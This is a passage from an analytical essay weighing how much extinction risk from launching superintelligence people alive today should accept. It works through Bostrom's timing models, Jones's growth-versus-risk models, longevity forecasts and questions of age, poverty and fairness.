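*Swedish centenarian health* reports that Swedes born in 1922 had a 2.0% chance of reaching 100 if they were women and 0.5% if they were men. Andrade and his co-authors used six forecasting methods on 23 rich countries and found that life expectancy would rise 37% to 52% more slowly for people born between 1939 and 2000 than it did for those born between 1900 and 1938. In their forecasts, no generation born in any of those years has a life expectancy of 100. Even when they assumed death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, life expectancy rose much more slowly than it had for the earlier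 group.

The critics mostly accept these numbers and object to the word "implausible". De Grey said the paper gives solid evidence that lifespans will rise by more than a decade only with fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but no reason to think the breakthroughs won't happen. Mair agrees that medicine has not slowed human ageing, but adds that nobody has put into practice a strategy meant to slow it. Blagosklonny (2021) argues similarly in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that treatments that postpone the diseases of old age in animals also extend their maximum lifespan, and that doctors have not yet used these treatments in people. Olshansky's paper itself describes the limits as "not brick walls". The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 had already been born, says the paper changes nothing, because both of them always thought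 reaching that age would take a breakthrough.

Olshansky's evidence gives some support to both sides of the argument about AI. The case for accelerating AI depends on the premise that ordinary medicine won't save people now alive, and the evidence supports that premise. But the evidence also shows how far medicine has to go, since AI could cure most of today's major killers and people would still live only about 110 years.

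### What the case for speed needs

Bostrom considers the possibility that ageing proves harder to treat. He supposes that a successful launch gives the average person 20 extra years, so that they can expect 60 more years instead of 40. In Bostrom's comparison between launching immediately and never launching, the highest risk of extinction worth accepting then falls from 97% to one third. The forecasts of Amodei and Olshansky give values in between, if we take the average living person to be 30 years old and assume that everybody gets the treatments at launch:

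| What a successful launch brings | Years left for the average person | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 extra years, with ageing itself untreated | 60 | 33% |
| Cures for most major causes of death (life expectancy of 110) | about 80 | 50% |
| A doubled lifespan of 150 | about 120 | 67% |
| The death rate of a 20-year-old, permanently | 1,400 | 97% |

A person can accept a high risk without being confident of the last row. If you thought there was a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 60, your average would be 194 years, and the highest acceptable risk would be 79%. Most of the 194 years come from the unlikely outcome. The argument can therefore hold even for people who are very sceptical about medicine, but only if they value their thousandth year about as much as their fiftieth. Many people probably wouldn't value years that way if they were gambling with their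 lives.

Better quality of life can also compensate for a shorter expected life. In the 20-year case, the acceptable risk rises from 33% to 67% if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and to 93% if it is ten times as good. If medical gains are modest, the case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on how much AI would improve everyday life.

These limits apply to a choice between building advanced AI now and never building it. In the Fast and Slow example, a presentist who counts years of life should prefer Slow if the medical gains are small. If medicine adds 20 years of life, the average person can expect about 54 more years under Fast and 56 under Slow.

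## What wealth would people alive today forgo?

If medicine after a launch added only twenty years to the average life, the highest risk worth accepting would be about a third, unless those years were also much better than life is now. Supporters of faster AI expect them to be better because they think AI will make nearly everyone rich. If so, people alive today would lose some years of abundance during a delay, in addition to the deaths. How much that loss matters depends mostly on how quickly extra income stops making a difference to a person.

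### What economists expect

Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth range from almost nothing to growth without historical precedent. Near the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) by about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year.

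The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate with those of Aghion and Bunel. Both estimates multiply four numbers: the share of the economy made up of tasks AI could do, the share of those tasks worth automating, the cost saving on each, and labour's share of the value produced. Acemoglu uses 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Aghion and Bunel use 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, which gives 6.8%. None of their inputs is more than three times his, but the differences multiply, so their estimate is about ten times as large. In 2026 Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues published three scenarios for the years to 2030, which work out at 0.12, 0.51 and 2.1 percentage points a year.

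Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption of AI could raise yearly world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Some growth theorists expect far more. If AI can do both research and ordinary work, new ideas and new machines could speed each other up. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

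*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, expert forecasters and members of the public. The median person in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in official medium-run forecasts. Even in a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year. The 69 economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Disagreement about the long run was mostly over how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less over how soon it would arrive.

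The evidence so far fits the cautious forecasts. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effects on American productivity and jobs still appear small, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. These findings don't tell us much about superintelligence, which nobody has used yet.

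### How quickly income stops mattering

An extra thousand dollars could nearly double a poor farmer's income, while a millionaire might not notice it. Economists describe this difference with a number, γ (gamma), the *curvature* of utility, where utility means how good someone's life is for them. If γ is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If γ is 2, it does a quarter as much good, and if γ is 3, an eighth.

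The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people live in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year. An extra dollar therefore does about 36 times as much good for someone at the poverty line as for the average American if γ is 1, and about 1,300 times as much if γ is 2.

So abundance would be worth most if it reached the very poor. But ending extreme poverty wouldn't take explosive growth. Paying all 800 million people in extreme poverty $3 a day would cost less than $900 billion a year, about an eighth of the gain Goldman Sachs expects. Rich countries could pay for this now but haven't, which is a reason to doubt that a larger world economy would end poverty by itself.

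### How much danger growth would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asked how long people should run an AI that makes them rapidly richer but might kill them all. In his first model, the AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. Each year it runs brings a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he admits he made up. A *planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the greatest expected well-being for everyone, chooses how many years to run the AI before shutting it down. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption stays constant afterwards.

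Let g be the growth rate, δ the annual risk and T the number of years. Consumption per person rises from c<sub>0</sub> to c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>, and humanity survives with probability e<sup>−δT</sup>. Jones uses a standard utility function:

**u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ)**, or **ū + log c** when γ = 1.

Jones assigns death a utility of zero and uses a constant, ū, to make being alive better than that. The value of ū is based on what Americans will pay for safety, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption.

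The planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, or ten years with these numbers. Another year of AI adds 10% to everyone's consumption but puts 1% of everyone's future at risk, so the gain and loss balance at that point. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less to gain from another 10%. They reach the stopping point much sooner if γ is high.

| γ | Years the AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
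|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At γ = 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. The expected gain is small for such a gamble. Utility rises from 6 to 10 if people survive, but because the chance of survival is only two-thirds, expected utility rises only to 6.7.

The answer also depends heavily on the annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never switch the AI on, for any of these values of γ. A 2% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is an expected loss of 12% of a year's consumption, and the AI adds only 10%.

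### Why infinite wealth is not enough

At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the average American's today. The average American's utility is 6 today, and it would approach 7 but never reach it as consumption grew. A utility function with a ceiling like this is called *bounded*. Even infinite wealth would make the average American's life only a sixth better, or a twelfth better at γ = 3. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

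Jones's second model shows how this affects the acceptable risk. People decide once whether to adopt AI, and if they do, they face the entire extinction risk at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

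| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, partly because people would get richer without AI. More modest growth forecasts lower the acceptable risk further. With the 3.5% growth that economists expect in the rapid scenario, and no change in the death rate, it is about 10% when γ is close to 1 and about 2% when γ is 2.

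At γ = 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use higher values, but some evidence supports lower ones. The amount people pay for a year of life should rise by a little over 2% for each 1% rise in income if γ = 2, and by about 1.2% if γ = 1. Comparisons between countries usually find a figure close to 1%. They cover only the incomes people have now, though, so they are weak evidence about people fifty times richer.

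The ceiling might also rise as people invent new things to buy. Tom Houlden credits this point to the economist Philip Trammell in a 2024 forum post that extends Jones's model and is also called *The AI Dilemma*. A thousand years ago, no amount of wealth could have bought antibiotics. If AI led to inventions that important, income would keep improving life for longer than Jones's formula implies.

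With a fixed ceiling, however, money can't produce the twofold or tenfold improvements in quality of life that some of Bostrom's examples require. If medicine adds twenty years of life, the one-sixth improvement possible at γ = 2 raises the highest acceptable risk from 33% to 43%, whereas a doubling would raise it to 67%. At γ = 1, consumption would have to rise 400-fold to double the quality of life through income. Most of the improvement would have to come from something else, such as an end to chronic pain or depression.

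### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that deaths from illness and deaths from AI are "in the same units". Death is the same loss to a person whether cancer or AI causes it, so preventing one kind of death can directly offset the risk of the other. Extra consumption offsets less risk because, at that γ, it barely raises utility.

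Discounting explains the size of the jump. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and 1% of people die each year, so each future year has an expected value 2% lower than the year before. When the death rate halves, the yearly drop is 1.5%, which makes the whole future worth a third more. People could accept a 25% chance of losing that larger future and be no worse off on average. Faster growth raises that 25% by only a few percentage points.

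Jones's planner also counts people born later, but the table still holds if we leave out births and read the 1% as the rate at which people alive today discount their own futures. In his most extreme result, which gives much more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because a lower death rate makes the population grow and many more people benefit. If we count only people alive today and don't discount their futures at all, it rises only to just over half, because halving the death rate doubles how long each of them can expect to live.

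### Ordinary growth and time for safety work

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the AI is switched off. Houlden let the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI isn't running, and spread the extinction risk over the years when the AI is running. With γ close to 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. At γ = 2, the planner should not switch the AI on at all, unless people discount the future by more than about 7% a year. Running the AI is less worthwhile in this version because it adds only eight percentage points of growth, and the extra income goes to people who would have become richer anyway.

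Houlden then asked whether a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it removed 5% or 10% of the annual risk. He assumed that the AI would bring 30% growth, so a pause meant giving up a lot. The pause helped only when γ was low and either people discounted the future lightly or the pause removed the full 10%. At best it made the future about 3% more valuable, and in other cases around 0.4% less valuable.

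Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by a tenth for each year of waiting. In one case the planner waited five years and cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%, and in another the planner waited thirteen years and cut it to 0.27%. People who care more about the future should wait longer, because they lose less by postponing growth and gain more from surviving. The original results suggested that a pause was rarely worthwhile if γ was high, but in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code. In the corrected results, pausing is best in some cases where his table had shown no pause.

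Houlden counts lost growth as the only cost of these pauses. He leaves out the people who would die of ordinary causes while waiting, so his figures would overstate how long people alive today should wait if AI would also save lives. He also warns that a pause makes AI safer only if researchers use it for safety work.

### Who would get the money

In Jones's models, everyone consumes the same amount, but AI could make the world much richer without making most living people much better off. In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect the richest tenth of American households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050. They also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. Korinek has modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity grows by more than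 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

The higher γ is, the faster extra income loses its value as people get richer, and the more it matters who receives the gains. Suppose the richest tenth of people consume half of everything, and AI doubles total consumption. At γ = 2, doubling everyone's consumption would add about 60 times as much well-being as giving the whole increase to the richest tenth, and at γ = 1 it would add about six times as much. So someone who thinks growth justifies a large risk needs to believe that the gains would spread, or that extra income keeps mattering even to the rich.

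Many economists think the gains from AI would spread. The Financial Times polled 94 of them in 2026, and 54% said that many or nearly all countries in the G20, a group of large economies, would see substantial gains from AI over the next decade. According to Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, they expected firms everywhere to adopt the technology, much as electricity and computers spread beyond the countries that invented them, and they did not foresee massive job losses. Others warned that most of the benefit would go to the owners of leading companies in the United States and China. Gains across the G20 would also be weak evidence that the very poor would benefit, since most of them live in sub-Saharan Africa, where South Africa is the only country with its own seat.

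If explosive growth raised world output 55-fold, a 2% tax could give every person today's average income. But the people who owned the AI might have enough power to prevent the tax, and workers would have lost their bargaining power if nobody needed their labour. Economists who study AI are also divided about such payments. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 37% of the economists supported a universal basic income, while 72% supported retraining workers, which would be little help if AI could do nearly every job.

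### What a delay costs in income and in deaths

If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave people about 8% poorer at every later date than they would otherwise be, and a ten-year delay would leave them 55% poorer. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year today would consume about $49,000 a year at the end of a ten-year delay, instead of $109,000 without it.

Jones's utility function can convert this into years of life, to compare it with the deaths. The table shows the loss to the average living person, assuming that people start at the average American's consumption, live another forty years and share equally in the growth. It also assumes that AI would have prevented all deaths among people now alive, using the earlier figures of 62 million in one year and 650 million in ten. A risk that the launch fails would reduce all the entries in the same proportion.

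| What the delay costs | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Income, with 3.5% growth and γ = 2 | 19 days | 5 months |
| Income, with 10% growth and γ = 2 | 47 days | 14 months |
| Income, with 10% growth and γ = 1 | 6 months | 4.7 years |
| Deaths, if each person saved would have gained 20 years | 55 days | 19 months |
| Deaths, if each person saved would have gained 1,400 years | 10.6 years | 111 years |

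If people would live for centuries after a launch, the deaths during a delay are such a large loss that we can almost ignore the lost income. If medicine would add only a couple of decades, the income matters about as much as the deaths at γ = 2, and several times as much at γ = 1. Abundance therefore matters most to people who doubt that AI will greatly improve medicine and who think that having more money keeps making life better. Leaving the deaths aside, a one-year delay would make up for the lost income if it lowered the extinction risk by about 0.3 percentage points at γ = 2, or about one point at γ = 1.

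Bostrom finds that the effect of future quality of life on the best date to launch AI levels off, so a future 10,000 times better than the present supports hardly more haste than a moderately better one. Once the future looks that good, the timing depends mostly on people's chances of living to see it. Someone who survives a ten-year wait for the wealth can still enjoy it, provided the launch doesn't kill them.

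The table doesn't apply to the world's poor, because Jones fitted his formula to Americans. At γ = 2, the formula implies that life is worse than death for anyone consuming less than about $5,700 a year, which would include billions of people who plainly want to go on living. The γ = 1 version avoids this problem. For someone living on $3 a day, a one-year delay would then be equivalent to losing 1.3 years of their present life, compared with about six months for the average American, as long as the growth reached them at the same rate.

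## Should older, sicker and poorer people accept more risk?

A failed launch of superintelligence would kill a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old alike, but the 20-year-old has more time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom models a single average person, though he grants that the best launch date varies from person to person. He thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure.

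### If the choice were now or never

Age makes almost no difference if the only choice is between launching now and never launching. If a safe launch brings 1,400 years of life, a person with 60 years left gains on average as long as the extinction risk is below about 96%. For a person with nine years left, the limit is about 99%. The limits are close because 60 and nine years are both small compared with 1,400. According to the LessWrong comment *The go/no-go model*, this calculation was never meant to show that such risks are "acceptable".

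Age matters more if the medical gains are smaller. If a safe launch gave everybody only 20 extra years, the person with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25%, and the person with nine years left up to 69%.

### When people can wait

Waiting a year has a cost and two benefits. You might die during the year and miss the launch. But you get another year of ordinary life, and the launch becomes safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the cost and the benefits balance when the extinction risk is

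**(m − n) / (m + r)**

Below this level of risk, you are better off launching at once. Here m is your yearly risk of dying without superintelligence, n is your yearly risk after a safe launch (1 in 1,400, or about 0.07%), and r is the rate of safety progress, which is about 0.105 if a year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

Bostrom assumes that m stays the same throughout a person's life, but the rule still works if m rises with age, as long as you use your risk of dying at the time of the decision. The table below applies the rule to Americans, using the average of men's and women's 2023 death rates from the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. The results are new calculations, not Bostrom's own, but they use his formula, keep his assumption of 1,400 years of life after a safe launch, and count every year of life equally.

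| Age today | Chance of dying within a year | Launch at once if the extinction risk is below | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08% | 0.1% | 23 years | 28 years |
| 35 | 0.19% | 1% | 17 years | 21 years |
| 50 | 0.41% | 3% | 10 years | 15 years |
| 65 | 1.3% | 11% | 4 years | 9 years |
| 80 | 4.8% | 32% | none | 3 years |

Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and waiting 23 years would cut that to about 2%. About 4% of 20-year-olds would die during the wait, but their overall chance of being alive after the launch would still rise from 80% to about 95%. Fewer than one in a hundred 80-year-olds would survive the wait.

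The 0.1% figure for 20-year-olds does not show the difference between the sexes. A 20-year-old man should favour launching once the risk is below about 0.5%. A 20-year-old woman should not accept any risk yet, because her 0.04% yearly chance of dying is already lower than the rate Bostrom assumes after a safe launch. On LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting perspective would favour developing AI much more slowly. Healthy young people in rich countries are already close to being individually safe.

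A long enough wait harms the young too, because some of them will die before it ends. Americans who turn 20 in 2026 and are insured under Social Security have a 13% chance of dying before normal retirement age, according to *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026). This is why the best wait in the table is a few decades rather than a lifetime.

Bostrom's average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, the same as an American aged about 73. If safety improves by 10% a year, that person should launch once the extinction risk is below 19%. If we instead use the actual world death rate of 0.76% a year and count everyone equally, the threshold is about 6%.

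The earlier choice between Fast and Slow also divides people by age. Under Fast, everyone has a 90% chance of living to see the cures. Under Slow, which takes ten years and carries a 4% risk, the chance is about 95% for a 20-year-old American and 41% for an 80-year-old. The two options are equally good at age 51. Death rates are higher in most other countries, so the worldwide dividing age would be somewhat lower, but half the world's people are under about 31. Most people now alive would therefore probably have better chances under Slow. Fast still leads to 130 million fewer expected deaths, because the old would lose much more under Slow than the young would under Fast.

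The table shows what would be best for people who care only about their own survival, but many people also care about other things. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may also differ from their interests because they disagree about how dangerous AI is or misjudge what is good for them. Häggström, for instance, is 58, an age at which an American man should favour launching once the risk is below about 8%, but he finds acceleration abhorrent, partly because he cares about future generations and partly because he thinks the present race threatens his own chances of reaching 65.

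### Illness and poverty

Like old age, serious illness raises the risk a person should accept, but it can do so by much more. Someone with a 20% chance of dying within a year should want a launch once the risk is below about 68%, whatever their age. For a patient with a life expectancy of one year, the threshold is 90%.

These figures assume that the cures arrive on the day of the launch. If they took ten years to reach an 80-year-old, she would have only about a 43% chance of living long enough to get them. That would give her more reason to hurry, because a one-year delay would push the cures back from age 90 to 91, and about 14% of 90-year-olds die within a year. The risk below which she should want a launch would rise from 32% to nearly 60%. If the treatments came at once but added only 20 years to her life, that threshold would be about 20%.

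Bostrom argues that people with a poor quality of life can rationally accept more risk, because they have less to lose and more to gain. But in his model, poverty gives little reason to hurry to someone who weighs every future year equally. If life after a launch would be twice as good as life now, the risk at which a 20-year-old should launch rises only from 0.1% to about 0.5%, and even a tenfold improvement raises it only to 0.7%. Ten more years of poverty matter little to someone who can expect more than a thousand good years afterwards if they survive.

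The result changes if people value later years less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, so ten bad years become a large part of the total. The 20-year-old should then accept a risk of 11% if life would be twice as good, and 20% if it would be ten times as good. At the same discount rate, an 80-year-old should accept 26% if life would be no better, 35% if it would be twice as good, and 41% if it would be ten times as good. So the argument that young poor people should want AI sooner depends on their valuing later years less, and on the gains reaching them.

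Some of the evidence Bostrom cites suggests that chronic illness does not lower quality of life enough to matter here. Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues (1998) asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most a month. This implies that they valued a year in their present state at no less than eleven twelfths of a healthy one, which leaves little room for better health alone to double their quality of life. Their illnesses would still be a reason to hurry, because of the risk of death.

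### Giving priority to the worse off

*Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians think it would be better to help a poor person than a rich one even if both would benefit equally, which goes beyond the point that an extra dollar does more good for someone poor.

Bostrom argues that prioritarians, who give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, should want superintelligence sooner than people who weigh everyone's interests equally. The worse off have less to lose, and the old and sick among them have less time to wait for the risk to fall. For one 80-year-old and one 20-year-old whose interests count equally, with safety improving by 10% a year, launching once the risk falls below 19% is best for the two combined. That threshold rises to 24% if the 80-year-old's interests count twice as much, and drops to 13% if the 20-year-old's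 do.

Bostrom considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, so poor people may have more years ahead of them and giving them priority might favour waiting. He answers that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap is much smaller for the remaining years of people now alive, but on average the poor can still expect to die sooner.

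This answer uses the wrong measure. In his own model, the best time to launch depends on how likely people are to die in the next few years, not directly on how many years they have left. A 60-year-old in Nigeria has more reason to hurry than a 60-year-old in Japan. But Nigeria's median age is about 18 and Japan's is nearly 50, and because its population is so old, Japan has a higher annual death rate than many much poorer countries. Giving extra weight to people in poor countries could therefore favour a later launch, unless people there are impatient for a better life. The prioritarian argument is stronger for the sick, who are badly off and likely to die soon.

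### Is an old person badly off?

Whether prioritarians should favour the old depends on whether having lived a long time makes someone better or worse off. Bostrom considers four answers.

One argument is that people with fewer years left are worse off, because being about to fall ill and die is a misfortune. This gives extra weight to the old, and so favours an earlier launch.

The second answer is that people who have lived longer are better off because they have had more life. This favours the young and a later launch, although speed might still benefit other badly off people. Bostrom rejects this answer with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30, and the only dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just for having lived less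 time.

The third answer avoids this problem by counting the total length of a person's life. Both patients would die at 30 without the treatment, so their claims are equal. Among healthy people of different ages, it is less obvious who will have the shorter total life. An 80-year-old has already lived to 80, which a child may not do, but the child can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. Bostrom suggests that if recent gains in life expectancy continue in rich countries, people aged about 80 will have the shortest total lives. Since most people are much younger than that, this answer would tend to give the young less weight and favour an earlier launch.

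American figures don't support this. If death rates stayed as they were in 2023, an 80-year-old man could expect to reach 88 and a newborn boy only 76, according to the Social Security Administration. Its *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) finds that the death rate, adjusted for age and sex, fell by an average of 1% a year between 1900 and 2024. If death rates at every age kept falling that fast, a newborn could expect to reach about 86, a 40-year-old about 84 and an 80-year-old nearly 90. Middle-aged people would then have the shortest total lives, and the 80-year-olds who gain most from speed would have some of the longest. Bostrom's conclusion would follow only if medical progress were much faster than this. He thinks the picture in poor countries is unclear too, because so many children there die young.

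A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence would change the third answer. Suppose it came in 30 years and let everyone still alive live to 200. People who would die before then would become much worse off than everyone else, so a prioritarian would give their interests more weight, which favours developing AI faster. But everyone who expected to live another 30 years would have a strong reason to wait. Bostrom discusses the first effect in his treatment of priority and the second in another part of the paper.

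#### The full cup and fair innings

The fourth answer is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer than that does not make you significantly better off. This would favour a much later launch, because very long lives would lose most of their value, though a better quality of life would still count for something. The old would have little to lose from a launch, but also little claim to be saved by one. The young would have a great deal to lose, since a failed launch could stop them from reaching 70. Prioritarians would also give their interests more weight, because they might not reach 70 even without a failed launch.

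Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the problems that usually come with it. Extra years seem to be worth less at 85 because many people that age are ill, lonely or in pain, but a safe launch could restore their health and keep their friends alive too. He adds that old people often place a high value on living longer. In the study of hospital patients, the people making decisions for them underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time, and patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

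This is a good reply to the claim that life loses its value at 70. It is less effective against a related idea in medical ethics, the *fair innings* argument, which Bostrom associates with the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams. As he describes it, people who die before reaching a normal lifespan are cheated of their fair share of years, so those who haven't reached it yet should get priority for health care. Someone who believes this can agree that an 85-year-old would enjoy another century as much as anyone else, but still think a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to reach 70 than the 85-year-old has to reach 185.

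The fair innings argument favours waiting to launch AI, because an early launch puts at risk people who have not had their fair share of life in order to help people who have. Bostrom observes that if people normally lived to 500, that would presumably become the normal lifespan, and an 85-year-old might then seem cheated too. But nobody lives that long when the decision is made, and it would be strange to judge who has been treated unfairly by a lifespan that exists only if the launch goes well. The argument is weaker support for waiting many decades, since hundreds of millions of people would die before 70 in that time too.

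### Grandchildren and grandparents

Bostrom thinks that old people's love for their grandchildren and young people's love for their parents and grandparents roughly cancel out. He says much the same about friendship, since very old people have often outlived their friends and very young people have had little time to make any.

Caring about relatives can greatly change how much risk a person would accept. An 80-year-old who cared only about herself would want a launch once the risk was below 32%. If she had four 20-year-old grandchildren and cared about each of them as much as herself, she would want to wait until it was below 9%. A 20-year-old who cared as much about four 80-year-old grandparents would accept a risk of 27%, compared with 0.1% if he cared only about himself.

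These changes cancel out in total if love is equal in both directions, because each person's interests are then counted the same number of extra times. Love between generations may not be equal, since parents are often readier to make sacrifices for their children than children are for their parents, but this makes only a small difference. Suppose an 80-year-old cares about her 20-year-old relative as much as herself, and he cares about her half as much as himself. The best time to launch for the two of them together is once the risk is below 17%, compared with 19% if they love each other equally. Bostrom's claim therefore holds up fairly well for relatives who are already alive, as long as what they want for each other is more years of life.

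Many people also want their families to live on after them. Without a launch, a grandmother will probably die before the rest of her family, whereas a failed launch would kill them all together. A sum of expected years counts only the years each person loses, so it ignores whether five relatives die on the same day or over sixty years. A grandmother who thinks it would be much worse for her whole family to die at once should accept less risk than any of these figures suggest, and most of her grandchildren would probably feel the same way about the family.

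### Could people put off a launch for ever?

The differences between age groups create a problem for any rule that lets people with plenty of time left decide. In a footnote, Bostrom describes two ways a society could keep postponing a launch. The first comes from *hyperbolic discounting*, which means giving far more weight to what is about to happen than to what will happen later. A swimmer who has decided to go in may balk at the cold water, and would have to discount the future by something like 50% a minute for that hesitation to make sense. People who had agreed on a launch date might likewise think "not today" when it arrived, and again on each new date.

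Launch could also be postponed repeatedly without anybody changing their mind, if the people in charge were always young and healthy. With a risk of 20% today, a group of 20-year-olds would choose to launch in 23 years. By then they would be 43 and ready to go ahead, but a new group of 20-year-olds would be in charge. The risk would have fallen to about 2%, and the new group would want to wait about ten more years. Ten years later, their successors would want another five.

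Each postponement is shorter than the last, so they don't have to go on for ever. If 20-year-olds of both sexes always decided, using the averages in the table, the launch would come after about 49 years. If 20-year-old women always decided, it would never come, because their yearly risk of dying would always be lower than the risk after a safe launch. Each new group would want to wait, although nearly all of its members would come to want a launch as they got older. This result depends on Bostrom's assumption about death rates after a launch. If superintelligence cut the yearly risk of dying to 0.01%, even 20-year-old women would launch after about 40 years.

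Real decision-makers are usually much older. If people aged 60 always decided, they would launch after nine or ten years. Bostrom expects competition between companies or countries to prevent endless delay, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over the date. Leaders who are old or ill create the opposite danger, because they have a personal reason to launch while the risk is still high. Launching too early is harder to correct than a delay, which each new generation can reconsider, because nobody can undo a launch that has killed everyone.

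## Who would bear the risk of catastrophe, and must they agree to it?

Superintelligence would launch on the same date for everybody, so people who would rather have waited would face the same danger as people in a hurry. An average life expectancy, like the one behind Bostrom's 97% threshold for launching now rather than never, doesn't show this. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that P(doom) could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill.

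A reader on LessWrong used the footnote to argue against Bostrom. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as good as a certainty that 97% of people die while the other 3% live for another 1,400 years. Either way, the average person can expect 42 more years instead of 40. With 8.2 billion people alive, the second option would kill almost 8 billion to benefit about 250 million. The reader thought nearly everyone would find that horrible. He added that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse than the second option, because the 250 million survivors could have descendants.

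Bostrom replied that he had never meant the model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the gains and losses fall on different people and whether later years are worth less to them. The more detailed models later in his paper account for some of this. He also suggested that killing a random part of humanity might differ morally from letting technological progress continue, even if the numbers were the same.

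He is right about what the model shows, but the later models don't remove the problem. If each extra year is worth less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth less in both deals, so the deals stay equal. They also stay equal if old or poor people count for more, as long as a random draw picks the survivors. The reader's example starts with a 50% risk, which safety work cuts by 5% a year. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best time to launch is then when the risk is still 32%, and a launch that was certain to kill 32% of people would score just as highly.

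The distinction between killing and allowing progress doesn't help much either. If engineers knew that their system would kill 97% of people as a side effect, the company that switched it on would be doing more than allowing progress, even though nobody would have to kill anyone directly.

The objection is weaker when the risk is low. A launch certain to kill 1% of people and give everyone else very long lives would kill 82 million, about as many as now die in 16 months. Many people would still refuse it, but it isn't obvious that they would be right to.

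### Prospects and results

Bostrom treats the two deals as equal because he judges them *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand. Someone who judges this way can say that everyone has a reason to accept a launch that improves everyone's prospects. Someone who judges *ex post*, by how people actually end up, will reply that better prospects don't help the people who lose.

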